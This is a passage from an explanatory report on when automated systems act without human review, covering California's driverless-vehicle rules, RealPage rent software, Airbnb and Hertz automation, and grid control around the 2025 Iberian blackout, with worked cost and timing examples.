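California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026, and their emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) summarises the requirements in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The rules set licensing, permit and training standards for remote drivers and remote assistants. Companies must report system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles. If safety requires it, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, operating area or speed, or the weather in which its vehicles may drive.

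California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that companies must also answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. This limit covers only answering the call, and getting a car out of a fire engine's way may still take several minutes.

Emergency officials can also mark out an area electronically and require a company to keep its cars away. The company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV says it changed its definition of such an area to match state law, which requires the company to issue the direction. The deadline therefore applies to the company's instruction, so cars may still be leaving after it passes. A single instruction for a whole district avoids the queue that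 formed in the power cut, but it cannot free a car that others have blocked in.

A company that breaks the rule risks having its permit restricted or suspended. Police can also cite companies for their cars' traffic violations. Koopman told ABC7 News (*Driverless cars can now get citations*) that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, but a record of violations might still influence its behaviour.

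There are no federal standards for remote assistance. In March 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices and was preparing a bill on network delay, reporting, and the location and qualifications of remote staff. A limit on network delay would not have prevented the failures in San Francisco, because Waymo's assistants had too many requests during the power cut and Cruise's car began to move before its remote staff had connected.

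### Whether fewer questions mean a safer car

Waymo says that software improvements have materially reduced requests for help per mile. Motional reports that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent. Operators see such declines as evidence of progress, since a car that can handle more situations needs less help. It also depends less on its network connection, and its requests are less likely to overwhelm staff in an emergency. Motional's figures are weaker evidence than they appear, however, because a category's share can also fall when other requests increase.

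Markey's office replies that the public cannot judge how autonomous these cars are without knowing how often they request remote assistance. Waymo gave Markey two reasons for withholding the figure that are difficult to reconcile: the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding its system's performance, and the data would give competitors deep insight into its engineering progress.

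Even a published decline in requests for remote help would be ambiguous, because a company can reduce requests either by improving its software or by letting the same software proceed when it is less certain. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 difficult situations, requests help with 200 and gets 1 percent of the other 800 wrong, which makes eight mistakes. An update then cuts the requests by three-quarters, to 50. If the software has improved and now gets only 0.5 percent of the remaining 950 wrong, it makes about five mistakes. If the company has only lowered the certainty required to proceed without help, and the cars get 2 percent of the 150 additional cases wrong, the total rises to 11.

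Crash records are better evidence because they include mistakes the car made without requesting help. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This is the company's own comparison, and a good average over ordinary driving is weak evidence of how the cars would perform in a rare event that affects hundreds of them at once. A regulator could learn more from response times during such events, including the longest waits, and from reviewing cases in which a car proceeded without help and made a mistake. California's new reports on immobilised cars and hard braking should help regulators find some of those cases.

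## Rental platforms: prices, screening and automatic charges

Rental companies use software to set prices, reject customers and charge for damage. Most of these decisions, including Hertz's damage charges, could wait minutes or days, so speed alone cannot explain why nobody reviews them.

### How RealPage's software sets rents

RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest American provider of software that recommends apartment rents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the department's settlement with the company. Two RealPage products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, recommend a price for each floor plan (a group of similar apartments in one building) and then for each apartment.

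In AI Revenue Management, one model predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply, and two others predict how likely current tenants are to renew. The software also factors in how many apartments the landlord wants to let, and a lower target tends to produce a higher rent. Before the settlement, both products used confidential data from competing landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts.

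A landlord could have staff consider each recommendation or switch on automatic acceptance. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) defines this as a feature that accepts or implements a recommended price if the price meets set conditions, such as a maximum increase or decrease. If a landlord allows changes of up to 3 percent and the current rent is $2,000, a recommendation of $2,050 takes effect automatically, while one of $2,080 waits for a person to decide. By the do-nothing test, the software acts in the first case and advises in the second.

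Small automatic changes can add up. If the landlord measures each change from the previous day's price, ten daily increases of 2 percent raise a rent of $2,000 to about $2,440 without anyone approving the total increase.

RealPage's software can change its recommendation daily, but the most common American lease lasts 12 months. Suppose the software recommends raising a $2,000 rent by 2 percent and a manager takes a day to agree. The landlord loses money only if somebody signs a lease at the old rent that day, which would cost $40 a month, or $480 over a 12-month lease. If there is a one in 30 chance that somebody leases a vacant apartment on a given day, the expected loss from the delay is $16.

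The volume of recommendations is a better argument for automatic acceptance. A company that reviewed recommendations for 1,000 floor plans every day, at three minutes each, would need 50 hours of work a day, or six to seven employees. But it could update its rents once a week instead, which would reduce the work to little more than one full-time job.

### What the Justice Department alleged

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six property management companies as defendants. They alleged that RealPage and the landlords had unlawfully shared confidential data and aligned rents, and that RealPage had monopolised the market for rent-pricing software or tried to.

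The complaint also alleges that RealPage pushed clients to adopt automatic acceptance, and that its software made recommendations easy to accept and "more difficult and time-consuming" to decline. If so, even landlords who kept a person in charge had a weaker check than it appeared, because a busy manager who doubted a recommendation might accept it to save time.

The department also objected to how the software limited its recommendations. The software calculated a price floor and ceiling from competitors' data but allegedly treated only the floor as binding. Suppose the floor was $1,800 and the ceiling was $2,200. If the software calculated $1,700 for one building and $2,300 for another, it would recommend $1,800 and $2,300. The average would rise from $2,000 to $2,050 only because the software raised the low price without lowering the high one.

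Better human review would probably not have prevented the alleged harm. A manager reviewing rents works for the landlord and has good reason to accept an increase if competitors are raising their rents too. She sees only her own company's recommendations, so she cannot tell how the software is affecting rents across the city. Still, a manager who rejected the software's advice and cut the rent to fill an empty apartment would have been competing with other landlords, and automatic acceptance removed some chances to do that.

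### The settlement and the state laws

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Under the terms Newsday described when the department announced the deal, RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing.

The proposed judgment bars RealPage from using competing landlords' confidential data when it calculates a rent, with narrow exceptions. For example, if a building has less than two years of records and its owner has no comparable data, RealPage may use data from a building in a different metropolitan area. RealPage may still train its models on competitors' data that is at least 12 months old and does not come from a current lease.

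Automatic acceptance remains legal, but each landlord must set its limits. RealPage may not make recommendations harder to reject or reward landlords for accepting them. It must also let landlords set the software to go as far below the price floor as it goes above the ceiling. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the department can extend this period by up to 18 months. The department may also inspect the software's code. The judgment lasts seven years, but the department can end it after four.

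A landlord can therefore still set generous limits and never look at a recommended rent. The settlement mostly changes the information used to set the price, which addresses an allegation of coordination better than requiring human approval would. Perlman (2026), in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, reports that a pro-enforcement group criticised the deal, but the government told the court that the deal fully resolved the concerns.

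North Carolina confirmed after the approval that its own case was still active, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. The state alleges that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas. According to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*, RealPage has argued that the federal deal leaves the states nothing to sue over, and a group of states has asked the court to reject that argument.

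Renters sued separately, and in October 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million with dozens of corporate landlords (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). A legal expert said this was "not the final word necessarily" in litigation over algorithmic pricing (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

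New York and California passed laws on pricing software in October 2025. New York's law targets software that coordinates rents between landlords, and RealPage challenged it in court on free-speech grounds the following month. California's law covers shared pricing algorithms in every industry and also forbids coercing a business into adopting a recommended price. Neither law requires a person to approve each rent.

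### Airbnb's automatic prices and the Los Angeles fires

Airbnb, which lists homes for short stays, also offers hosts automatic pricing. A host switches it on and sets a minimum and maximum nightly price, and the software adjusts the price between them. *Transformation of the Sharing Economy in the Age of AI* (2026) lists demand, season, local events and competitors' prices among the factors the software uses. This resembles automatic acceptance with limits that each landlord sets, except that Airbnb also runs the marketplace where guests see the price.

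Some of these prices have a deadline. A host cannot sell a night once it has passed, so she may have only hours to lower the price of a vacancy this evening, but she has months to consider the price of a week next summer. As with ride fares, the software can keep showing the current price while she considers a change.

The host's limits can also become outdated. California generally forbids landlords and hotels to raise prices by more than 10 percent after the government declares an emergency. Suppose a host normally charges $200 a night and has set a maximum of $400 for holiday weekends. A wildfire then forces thousands of people out of their homes, and the software raises the price to $300 as demand rises. That price is below the host's maximum but $80 above the legal limit, and she may be too busy dealing with the fire to notice.

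In July 2025 the Los Angeles city attorney sued Airbnb, alleging illegal price increases at more than 2,000 properties after the fires that January. In response, Airbnb pointed to its support for the recovery, including free emergency housing. An excessive price is illegal whether a host or software set it, so the number of properties does not show how much of the increase was automatic.

During the fires, asking every host to review their prices would have been too slow, but Airbnb could apply an emergency price cap to all the affected listings at once. In this case, the need for speed supports automatic protection for guests but not automatic price rises.

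### Screening guests and tenants

Airbnb also tries to predict which bookings will turn into unauthorised parties. When it announced the system for the United States and Canada in August 2022, it said the software looked at a guest's reviews and time on Airbnb, the length of the stay, whether it fell on a weekend, and how far away the guest lived. If the risk seems too high, the software stops the guest from booking an entire home.

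Airbnb had been testing the system in parts of Australia since October 2021 and reported 35 percent fewer unauthorised parties there. The figure suggests that the software helped, but it doesn't show how many harmless guests the software turned away. That number matters because software can always prevent more parties by blocking more bookings.

A blocked guest can still use Airbnb to book a hotel room or a private room, where the host is more likely to be present. This may be a small inconvenience for a couple on holiday, but a room is less useful to a family of five whose house has flooded and who need somewhere nearby for the weekend. The software is also more likely to flag the family because they live close to the home they want to book, and the option of a room does not give them a chance to explain why.

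Airbnb has good reasons to decide quickly. Many hosts let guests book instantly, and a guest who has to wait may choose a different home or another site. But if the stay is three weeks away, Airbnb could hold the dates for a few hours while an employee considers the family's explanation. The employee would not always do better than the software, since someone planning a party can lie to her. She would help most when the guest can prove something the software has no data on, for instance with an insurance letter about the flood.

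Landlords have more time to screen tenants, who may live in the apartment for years. *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions* was a class action in Massachusetts against SafeRent, a company that scores rental applicants. One of the plaintiffs, Mary Louis, had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that would have covered much of her rent. The management company of a building where she applied rejected her because of her SafeRent score. When she tried to appeal with evidence that she had paid rent on time for years, the management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

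The management company treated Louis's SafeRent score as final, so no one with the power to accept her considered her evidence. SafeRent could still say that it only advised the landlord, much as SCHUFA said of its credit scores. The plaintiffs argued that the score put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage because it relied too heavily on credit history and ignored the vouchers.

SafeRent denied wrongdoing but settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million. It also agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless independent experts had validated the score. As with Uber's deactivations, lack of time was not the problem in Louis's case.

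### Hertz's damage scanner

Hertz began installing damage scanners at American airports in late 2024. Each car passes through a tunnel of cameras made by UVeye at pickup and again on return. Software compares the two sets of images, and if it finds new damage, it generates an itemised bill that the customer opens in a web app. TechSpot reports that customers often receive the results within minutes.

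The $440 charge for a scuffed wheel in Atlanta consisted of $250 for the repair, $125 for processing and $65 in administrative fees, according to Infobae's *La IA ya revisa autos de alquiler* (2026). The renter eventually decided not to pay. Infobae also describes a customer in Houston who filmed the supposedly damaged area right after receiving a notice and said there was no visible scratch.

Another renter's case, from Blumenthal's letter to Hertz, shows that having an employee present is not enough. Neither the renter nor a Hertz employee who inspected the car saw any damage, but the scanner flagged a dent. Hertz charged $195, of which only $80 was for the repair, and offered to reduce the total to $130 if the renter paid within a day. The employee may have missed a real dent, but somebody should still have compared her inspection with the images before sending the bill.

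Customers who want to object first deal with a chatbot, which can only flag the case for a person to review later. By their accounts, a person reviews the charge only after the bill has gone out and the customer has complained. Public attention sometimes seems to help. According to Mexico Business News' *Hertz Uses AI for Car Checks Amid Scrutiny and Disputes*, Hertz waived $350 in charges after one renter publicised them.

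Hertz defends scanning as more precise and consistent than manual inspection. In Infobae, it implied that complaints are rare relative to its business, saying it had scanned more than 675,000 rentals and only a small percentage had led to charges.

But the low rate of charges also makes review cheaper. If Hertz billed 3 percent of those rentals, it sent about 20,000 bills. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, less than a year's work for one full-time employee. Even if a review took ten minutes and cost $5 in wages, the $125 processing fee in the Atlanta case would have covered 25 reviews.

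An employee would need to judge whether a mark justifies a charge, as well as confirm that it exists. According to Blumenthal, UVeye reportedly advertises that its scanners detect five times as much damage as manual checks. Some of that is probably serious damage that employees used to miss, and some is probably light wear that they used to ignore. An employee cannot tell from the images alone whether a renter should pay for a one-inch scuff. Hertz could write a clear standard beforehand, but someone would still have to judge the borderline cases.

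Fox News reported that Hertz was still defending the scanners in 2026, when Jack Schlossberg, a candidate for Congress, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate them. Hertz has not announced that an employee now checks every charge before it goes out. The car-rental industry held its first open discussion of the issue that year. Romjue (2026) states his conclusion in the title, *AI Can Supply The Damage Data, But Operators Must Apply The Judgments*.

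### What waiting would cost

The table shows the estimated cost of delaying each decision by one day. The figures for rents and damage charges use the examples above, with interest at 10 percent a year on the late payment.

| Decision | What sets the deadline | Who could intervene | Cost of waiting a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an apartment's rent | The landlord's choice | The landlord's staff | About $16 per vacant apartment |
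| Changing a nightly price | The date of the stay | The host, or Airbnb for many hosts at once | Little for a distant date, possibly the whole booking for tonight |
| Blocking a suspected party | The guest's patience and the check-in time | Airbnb's staff or the host | Possibly the booking |
| Rejecting a tenant | Mostly the landlord's choice | The landlord's staff | About $66 if a $2,000 apartment stays empty |
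| Charging for damage | Hertz's choice | Hertz's staff | About 12 cents on a $440 bill |

The landlord might not lose even the $66, because staff can review a rejected application while the landlord keeps offering the apartment to others. If someone else takes it before the review is done, the rejected applicant loses her chance at it, so the review needs to be quick.

Volume is a stronger reason for automation at a large booking site. Suppose a site receives 300,000 bookings a day and flags 1 percent of them. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take 250 hours a day, the work of just over 30 employees on eight-hour shifts. A large company could afford this substantial cost, and it could start by reviewing the bookings of guests who object.

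A booking site also risks losing customers if it takes two hours to confirm a booking while a rival confirms instantly. Hertz runs little of this risk by delaying a damage charge, since the customer has already returned the car and cannot take that rental to a competitor.

Fraud is the best reason for software to act immediately. Someone who books with a stolen card may be inside the home before an employee has reviewed the booking, and the host may never recover the loss. Software can reasonably hold such a booking at once, as it would a suspicious bank payment, as long as a person reviews it before a genuine customer loses the stay. Billing a Hertz customer for a scratch is not similarly urgent.

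## Distributed energy dispatch

An electricity grid has to replace the output of a failed power station within seconds. Power lines store almost no energy, so generators and batteries must supply what customers are using at every moment. Automatic equipment makes the fastest corrections without human approval, and much of it follows fixed rules rather than using AI. Learned models matter more in slower decisions, such as when to charge a battery or what price to ask for its power. Many of these decisions now concern distributed energy resources, which are small generators, batteries and controllable loads spread across an electricity network.

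### What frequency measures

Alternating current completes 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. This rate, the grid's frequency, follows the speed of the large generators spinning in power stations. When customers draw more power than the sources supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning rotors, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When there is too much supply, the rotors speed up.

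Frequency shows whether supply and demand balance across the whole grid. A deviation can cross Britain "in the blink of an eye", according to *The partnerships keeping Great Britain's energy secure*, an explanation by the British grid operator, NESO. NESO has to keep the frequency within 1 percent of 50 Hz.

After a power station fails, the frequency initially changes at a rate of

(lost power × nominal frequency) / (2 × inertia constant × system size)

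The inertia constant is how many seconds the energy in the rotors could supply the system's full rated output. The factor of 2 appears because this energy grows with the square of the rotors' speed, so slowing them by 1 percent releases about 2 percent of it.

Suppose a grid loses 1 GW, the output of a large power station. If the system size is 30 GVA (gigavolt-amperes, a measure of generators' combined rating) and the inertia constant is 4 seconds, the frequency falls at

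(1 × 50) / (2 × 4 × 30) = 0.21 Hz per second

Britain starts disconnecting customers automatically at 48.8 Hz to protect the rest of the grid. With no response, the frequency would fall to that level in about six seconds, or slightly longer because some motors use less power as they slow down. According to the UK Energy Research Centre's commentary *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a fall in frequency in August 2019 left more than a million British customers without power for nearly an hour.

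Six seconds is too short for an engineer to understand the failure and choose a replacement. People do influence this deadline, though, by deciding how much inertia to keep on the grid. The example has 4 × 30 = 120 GVA·s of inertia, which was also Britain's minimum when NESO recommended lowering it to 102 in 2025. At 102, the same failure would lower the frequency to 48.8 Hz in about 4.9 seconds. NESO judged that the change would not materially increase the remaining risk over the following year, and recommended buying another 200 MW of fast automatic response to reduce that risk further.

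### The layers of grid control

Different equipment corrects the balance at different speeds. The four-second and five-minute intervals in the table are Australian figures.

| Time scale | What acts | Kind of controller | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a second | Batteries and generators that measure frequency themselves | Fixed rule | The rule and how much capacity to buy |
| Every 4 seconds | Central signals to selected generators and batteries | Usually a fixed formula | Its settings and the capacity on standby |
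| Every 5 minutes | Market dispatch | Optimiser | The limits and reserves it must respect |
| A day ahead | Plans for which power stations will run | Optimiser, often with learned forecasts | Whether to change the plan or start extra stations |

Britain's Dynamic Containment service is an example of the fastest layer. A battery in this service must begin to respond within half a second of a change in frequency, according to NESO's *Dynamic Services (DC/DM/DR)*, and reach full delivery within a second. The response depends only on how far the frequency is from 50 Hz. NESO specifies no output for deviations up to 0.015 Hz, then a gradual rise to 5 percent of the contracted power at 0.2 Hz. Between 0.2 and 0.5 Hz, the rule is

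output = 5% + 95% × (deviation − 0.2) / 0.3

If the frequency drops by 0.35 Hz to 49.65 Hz, a 10 MW battery delivers 52.5 percent of its capacity, or 5.25 MW. An engineer can check every possible response with simple arithmetic before the battery joins the service.

EDF, an energy company, describes what happens when Britain suddenly loses Viking Link, a cable carrying 1,400 MW from Denmark. Spinning machines slow the fall in frequency, and within the first second batteries deliver all the response that NESO, the grid operator, has bought through its Dynamic Moderation service. Other sources replace the lost power over the next two hours.

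Australia has a similar arrangement. In 2022 the market operator, AEMO, proposed a service with a one-second response because frequency was changing faster after failures. According to WattClarity's *About System Frequency*, a central controller then sends instructions every four seconds to bring the frequency back to 50 Hz. The controller has data on the whole grid's imbalance, so it can divide the correction fairly among the available sources, which a battery measuring frequency at its own terminals cannot do.

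Every five minutes, an optimiser decides how much power each source should produce and which sources should hold power in reserve. AEMO's *Guide to ancillary services in the national electricity market* explains that the optimiser makes these decisions together to minimise total cost. Suppose customers need 150 MW and the grid needs 20 MW in reserve. Station A can supply 100 MW at $40 per megawatt-hour and can also provide reserve. Station B can supply 100 MW at $70 but reacts too slowly to provide reserve. The optimiser runs A at 80 MW, holding its other 20 MW in reserve, and runs B at 70 MW. An employee who looked only at A would wonder why the cheaper station was not running at full power, just as a single Lyft match can look wrong by itself.

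Operators have the most room for judgement when they plan a day ahead. Some power stations need hours to start, so operators have to order them to start before knowing exactly how much wind and sunshine there will be. They can also start an additional station if the optimiser's plan leaves too little spare capacity. After that, the five-minute optimiser can only use the stations that are available.

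### How a virtual power plant divides an instruction

A virtual power plant is a large number of distributed energy resources that a company controls together as if they were one power station. The market may instruct it to deliver 9.5 MW for an hour, but its software has to decide what each battery should do. A simple method gives each battery a share in proportion to the power it has available:

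battery's share = instruction × (battery's available power / total available power)

A battery's available power is the output it can sustain for the whole hour. Suppose the company controls 5,000 home batteries with a maximum output of 5 kW each. Of these, 3,000 have enough charge to run at 5 kW for an hour. The other 2,000 have only 2 kWh above the reserve that their owners keep for power cuts, so they can sustain 2 kW. The total is 19 MW, and the instruction is for half of that, so the fuller batteries deliver 2.5 kW each and the others 1 kW.

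If 200 of the fuller batteries stop responding, the fleet falls 0.5 MW short. The software measures the shortfall and raises the output of the remaining batteries from 50 percent of their available power to about 53 percent. More elaborate software might spare worn batteries or predict when each household will need its own power, a task well suited to a learned model.

Nobody could usefully approve 5,000 shares before they took effect, and one wrong share would hardly matter. People have more influence when they decide how much charge owners may keep, how often the company may use the batteries and how much power it may promise from the fleet. Sending instructions over the internet may be too slow for the fastest services, so each battery can instead measure the grid frequency itself and follow a rule the company has already stored in it.

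Errors that affect the whole fleet are more serious. At 5 kW each, 200,000 batteries deliver 1 GW, so a faulty software update that stopped them all at once would cause the same loss as the power station failure in the worked example. The company therefore has good reason to update a few thousand batteries at a time. It also needs to know where the batteries are, because hundreds of them exporting power in one neighbourhood could raise the local voltage too far even if the fleet's total output were correct.

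### Automatic bidding

Bidding software, such as Tesla's Autobidder, decides when a battery should offer to buy or sell power, and at what price. These programs forecast prices, track the battery's charge and revise their offers as conditions change. They make the offers themselves rather than recommending them to a person. The market's optimiser then accepts or rejects the offers, and the battery charges or discharges accordingly.

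The main difficulty is that power sold now is not available later. Suppose a battery could sell its last charge immediately for $120 per megawatt-hour. Its software predicts a 40 percent chance that the price will reach $400 this evening and a 60 percent chance that it will be only $60. Waiting is then worth an average of

0.4 × 400 + 0.6 × 60 = $196

so the software asks for at least $196 and keeps the charge. If a new weather forecast reduces the chance of a high price to 10 percent, waiting is worth only $94 and the software sells at once. A small change in a learned forecast can therefore reverse what the battery does, although the rule for comparing the prices has stayed the same.

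Dispatch runs every five minutes, which leaves a trader enough time to approve the offers of one large battery. A 100 MW battery delivers about 8.3 MWh in five minutes, so selling at $120 per MWh instead of waiting for an expected $196 would lose about $630. A trader paid $60 an hour costs $5 per interval. For a 5 kW home battery, the same mistake would lose about three cents, too little to justify a person's review. The owner of a large battery who leaves every offer to software is therefore relying on the software being better than a trader, since a trader would have time to approve the offers.

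A battery's owner bears most of the cost of an ordinary bad trade. But if many owners use the same forecasting software, their batteries may all hold back power on the same evening and push up the price for everyone. As with rents recommended by RealPage's software, a person reviewing one owner's offers would not see this, so a market regulator would have to compare offers across owners.

### Xcel's locked thermostats

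Utilities can also balance the grid by reducing demand. On 30 August 2022, Xcel Energy took control of about 22,000 customers' thermostats in Colorado because of high temperatures and an unexpected loss of generation. It was the first time Xcel had done so in the six years of its voluntary AC Rewards programme, according to Colorado Politics' *Xcel Energy remotely adjusts thermostats during power emergency* (2022).

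Customers had received $100 for joining and a further $25 a year. They could normally override Xcel's settings, but not during an "energy emergency" (Washington Examiner, *Power company restricts Denver customers' thermostats over 'energy emergency'*, 2022). Denver7 spoke to a customer whose thermostat Xcel had locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C) while it was 90°F outside. Others wrote on social media that their homes had got as hot as 88°F (31°C). Xcel confirmed that the lock had lasted for hours and pointed out that the programme was voluntary.

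Consent is a reasonable defence for a small inconvenience, but a weaker one when the household includes a newborn or someone who is ill, especially since customers may have forgotten about an emergency power that Xcel had never used. Even if an Xcel employee approved the activation, that approval gave the person in the hot house no control.

A sudden loss of generation needs a response within seconds, but this restriction lasted for hours, so Xcel had time to allow exceptions. Its wish to limit them is understandable. If each thermostat saved 1 kW, the programme would reduce demand by 22 MW, and if half the customers overrode it, 11 MW of that saving would be lost when the grid needed it most. But if one household in 20 had an urgent reason to opt out, letting those households do so would reduce the saving by only about 1 MW. Xcel could also have let every thermostat resume cooling once a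 home became dangerously hot, without an employee assessing each case.

Xcel issued an emergency alert during another period of heat and a power plant outage in August 2025. A Colorado General Assembly brief cites the alert as an example of how utilities urge customers to use less electricity. An alert leaves each household in control of its electricity use, but the utility cannot know beforehand how many households will respond.

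### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, the electricity systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. In its final report, published in March 2026, a panel of 49 experts concluded that many factors had combined to cause a rapid rise in voltage and a cascade of disconnections, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The panel's explanation does not involve an AI failure.

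The blackout began with a voltage problem, not a frequency problem. Operators control voltage through reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without delivering net energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and anything that produces it, including lightly loaded power lines, raises the voltage.

The timeline combines the press briefing slides for ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) with *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's detailed account of the report.

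| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power and voltage oscillated, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19–12:22 | A slower oscillation affected much of Europe |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages began to rise as large renewable plants reduced their output |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, and the grid lost 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | A further 928 MW disconnected in several areas |
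| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnected |

Operators had calmed the oscillations by reconnecting lines within Spain and reducing exports. Both measures reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had fallen during the oscillations.

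Spain's renewable plants made the next voltage rise worse because they absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) estimates that large plants absorbed roughly 100 megavars less when they reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. The voltage rose until protective relays disconnected the installation near Granada, which had been absorbing another 165 megavars. Its loss raised the voltage elsewhere and caused more plants to disconnect.

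Operators had 57 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the Granada disconnection, then 22 seconds before the two countries began to lose synchronism. Only about 58 percent of reactor capacity was in use at 12:32, so they could still have connected more reactors, but staff had to choose and switch them manually. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's conclusion that manual voltage control was too slow for the final 38 seconds, when only automatic equipment could have limited the rise.

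Operators took longer to notice the problem because they had poor information. According to pv magazine, they could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the grid required and what generators were providing. The main transmission voltage near Granada was 417.9 kilovolts just before the disconnection, well below Spain's limit of 435. Relays at some plants measured the voltage on the other side of a transformer, where it could be too high even when the transmission voltage looked acceptable.

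Automatic protection also failed to prevent the blackout. As the frequency fell, equipment disconnected customers, as designed, to bring demand back into line with supply. Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that this also removed equipment that was absorbing reactive power and reduced the load on the lines, so the voltage rose further. The rule was designed for a shortage of power, not an excess of voltage, and nobody had time to override it.

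The panel found that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have stopped the cascade, but that more inertia would not have prevented the loss of synchronism. People had much longer to arrange the extra capacity than to react during the cascade. UKERC researchers in Britain note that Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had already identified the problem with renewable plants and was waiting for regulatory approval to change the rules. Portugal already required such plants to help control voltage. According to Bialek, Portugal had no voltage problem of its own, and its grid collapsed because Spain's did.

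On the day of Spain's 2025 blackout, Red Eléctrica asked for more thermal power stations to help control the voltage. The fastest needed about 90 minutes to warm up and had started only minutes before the collapse, according to Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025). *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) defines the "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. For that station to be ready by the collapse at 12:33, the last time to decide was about 11:03, an hour before the first oscillation.

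ENTSO-E's slides mark the first significant voltage variations at 10:30, and this warning would have left operators about half an hour to order the station to start. This calculation relies on hindsight, and operators who started a station whenever the voltage varied would probably have wasted a lot of money. Still, human judgement could have helped far more at 10:30 than at 12:32.

According to Bialek, Spain's energy regulator opened proceedings in April 2026 against Red Eléctrica over alleged "very serious" infringements and against power companies over alleged "serious" ones. The expert panel did not assign legal responsibility.

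### AI in grid control rooms

Grid engineers still do much of their work by hand. When a line is about to overload, they think of remedies, such as changing how lines connect or asking a power station to reduce its output, and test them in a simulator. Mussi and colleagues, who include researchers at the grid operators RTE (France) and TenneT (the Netherlands and Germany), describe a proposed AI assistant that would recommend remedies and learn from the engineers' responses. An engineer would still decide whether to use each remedy.

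An assistant of this kind has to leave the engineer enough time to disagree. Suppose automatic protection will disconnect an overloaded line in 20 minutes and a power station needs 12 minutes to reduce its output. The engineer therefore has eight minutes to decide. If the assistant takes one minute to suggest five remedies and she needs two minutes to check each one, she can properly consider only three. A shorter list would help her more, provided it included a good option.

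Software could also warn engineers before an emergency begins. Albustami and Taha have developed a program that predicts how the voltage at each protective relay would change if a particular plant disconnected or an operator switched a line. It identifies which relays would act before slower controls could respond, and searches for the cheapest fast correction. The program uses a physical model of the grid rather than a learned one.

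In simulations, including one that reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian blackout, the program flagged every event that led to further disconnections within the relays' response time. It also identified plants whose safety it had too little data to judge. That matters in Spain, where many protection settings did not match the requirements. Operators would still have to find out how often the program raises false alarms in a real control room.

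In closed-loop control, the software carries out its decision without waiting for an engineer. RTE has run competitions in which learning programs operate a simulated grid in this way. Simulation lets researchers study failures without causing a blackout, but a program that does well in simulation may still meet a combination of faults on a real grid that the simulation left out. Mussi and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning struggles with very large networks. Before such a program controlled a real grid, it would need checks that could block dangerous commands. It might also fall under the AI Act's duties for critical infrastructure.

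Automatic control is most justified when the grid needs a response within a few seconds, but a learned model may not be the best way to provide it. The expert panel recommended automatic switching of shunt reactors, which a fixed rule can do. For instance, the rule could connect a reactor whenever the voltage stays above a threshold for several seconds. Engineers can test such a rule much more thoroughly than a learned controller. An AI assistant would be more useful an hour or two earlier, when it could flag that the grid was running short of voltage control and an engineer would still have time to question the warning.

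## Limits set before the system acts

With preset limits, people decide beforehand what a system may not do, and software or hardware enforces the decision. Similarly, engineers write a rule for connecting a reactor months before the voltage rises. They have time to disagree, run simulations and change their minds, and the equipment then applies the rule within seconds.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out while turning an F-16 fighter over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him by radio three times to recover. At about the third call, an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up.

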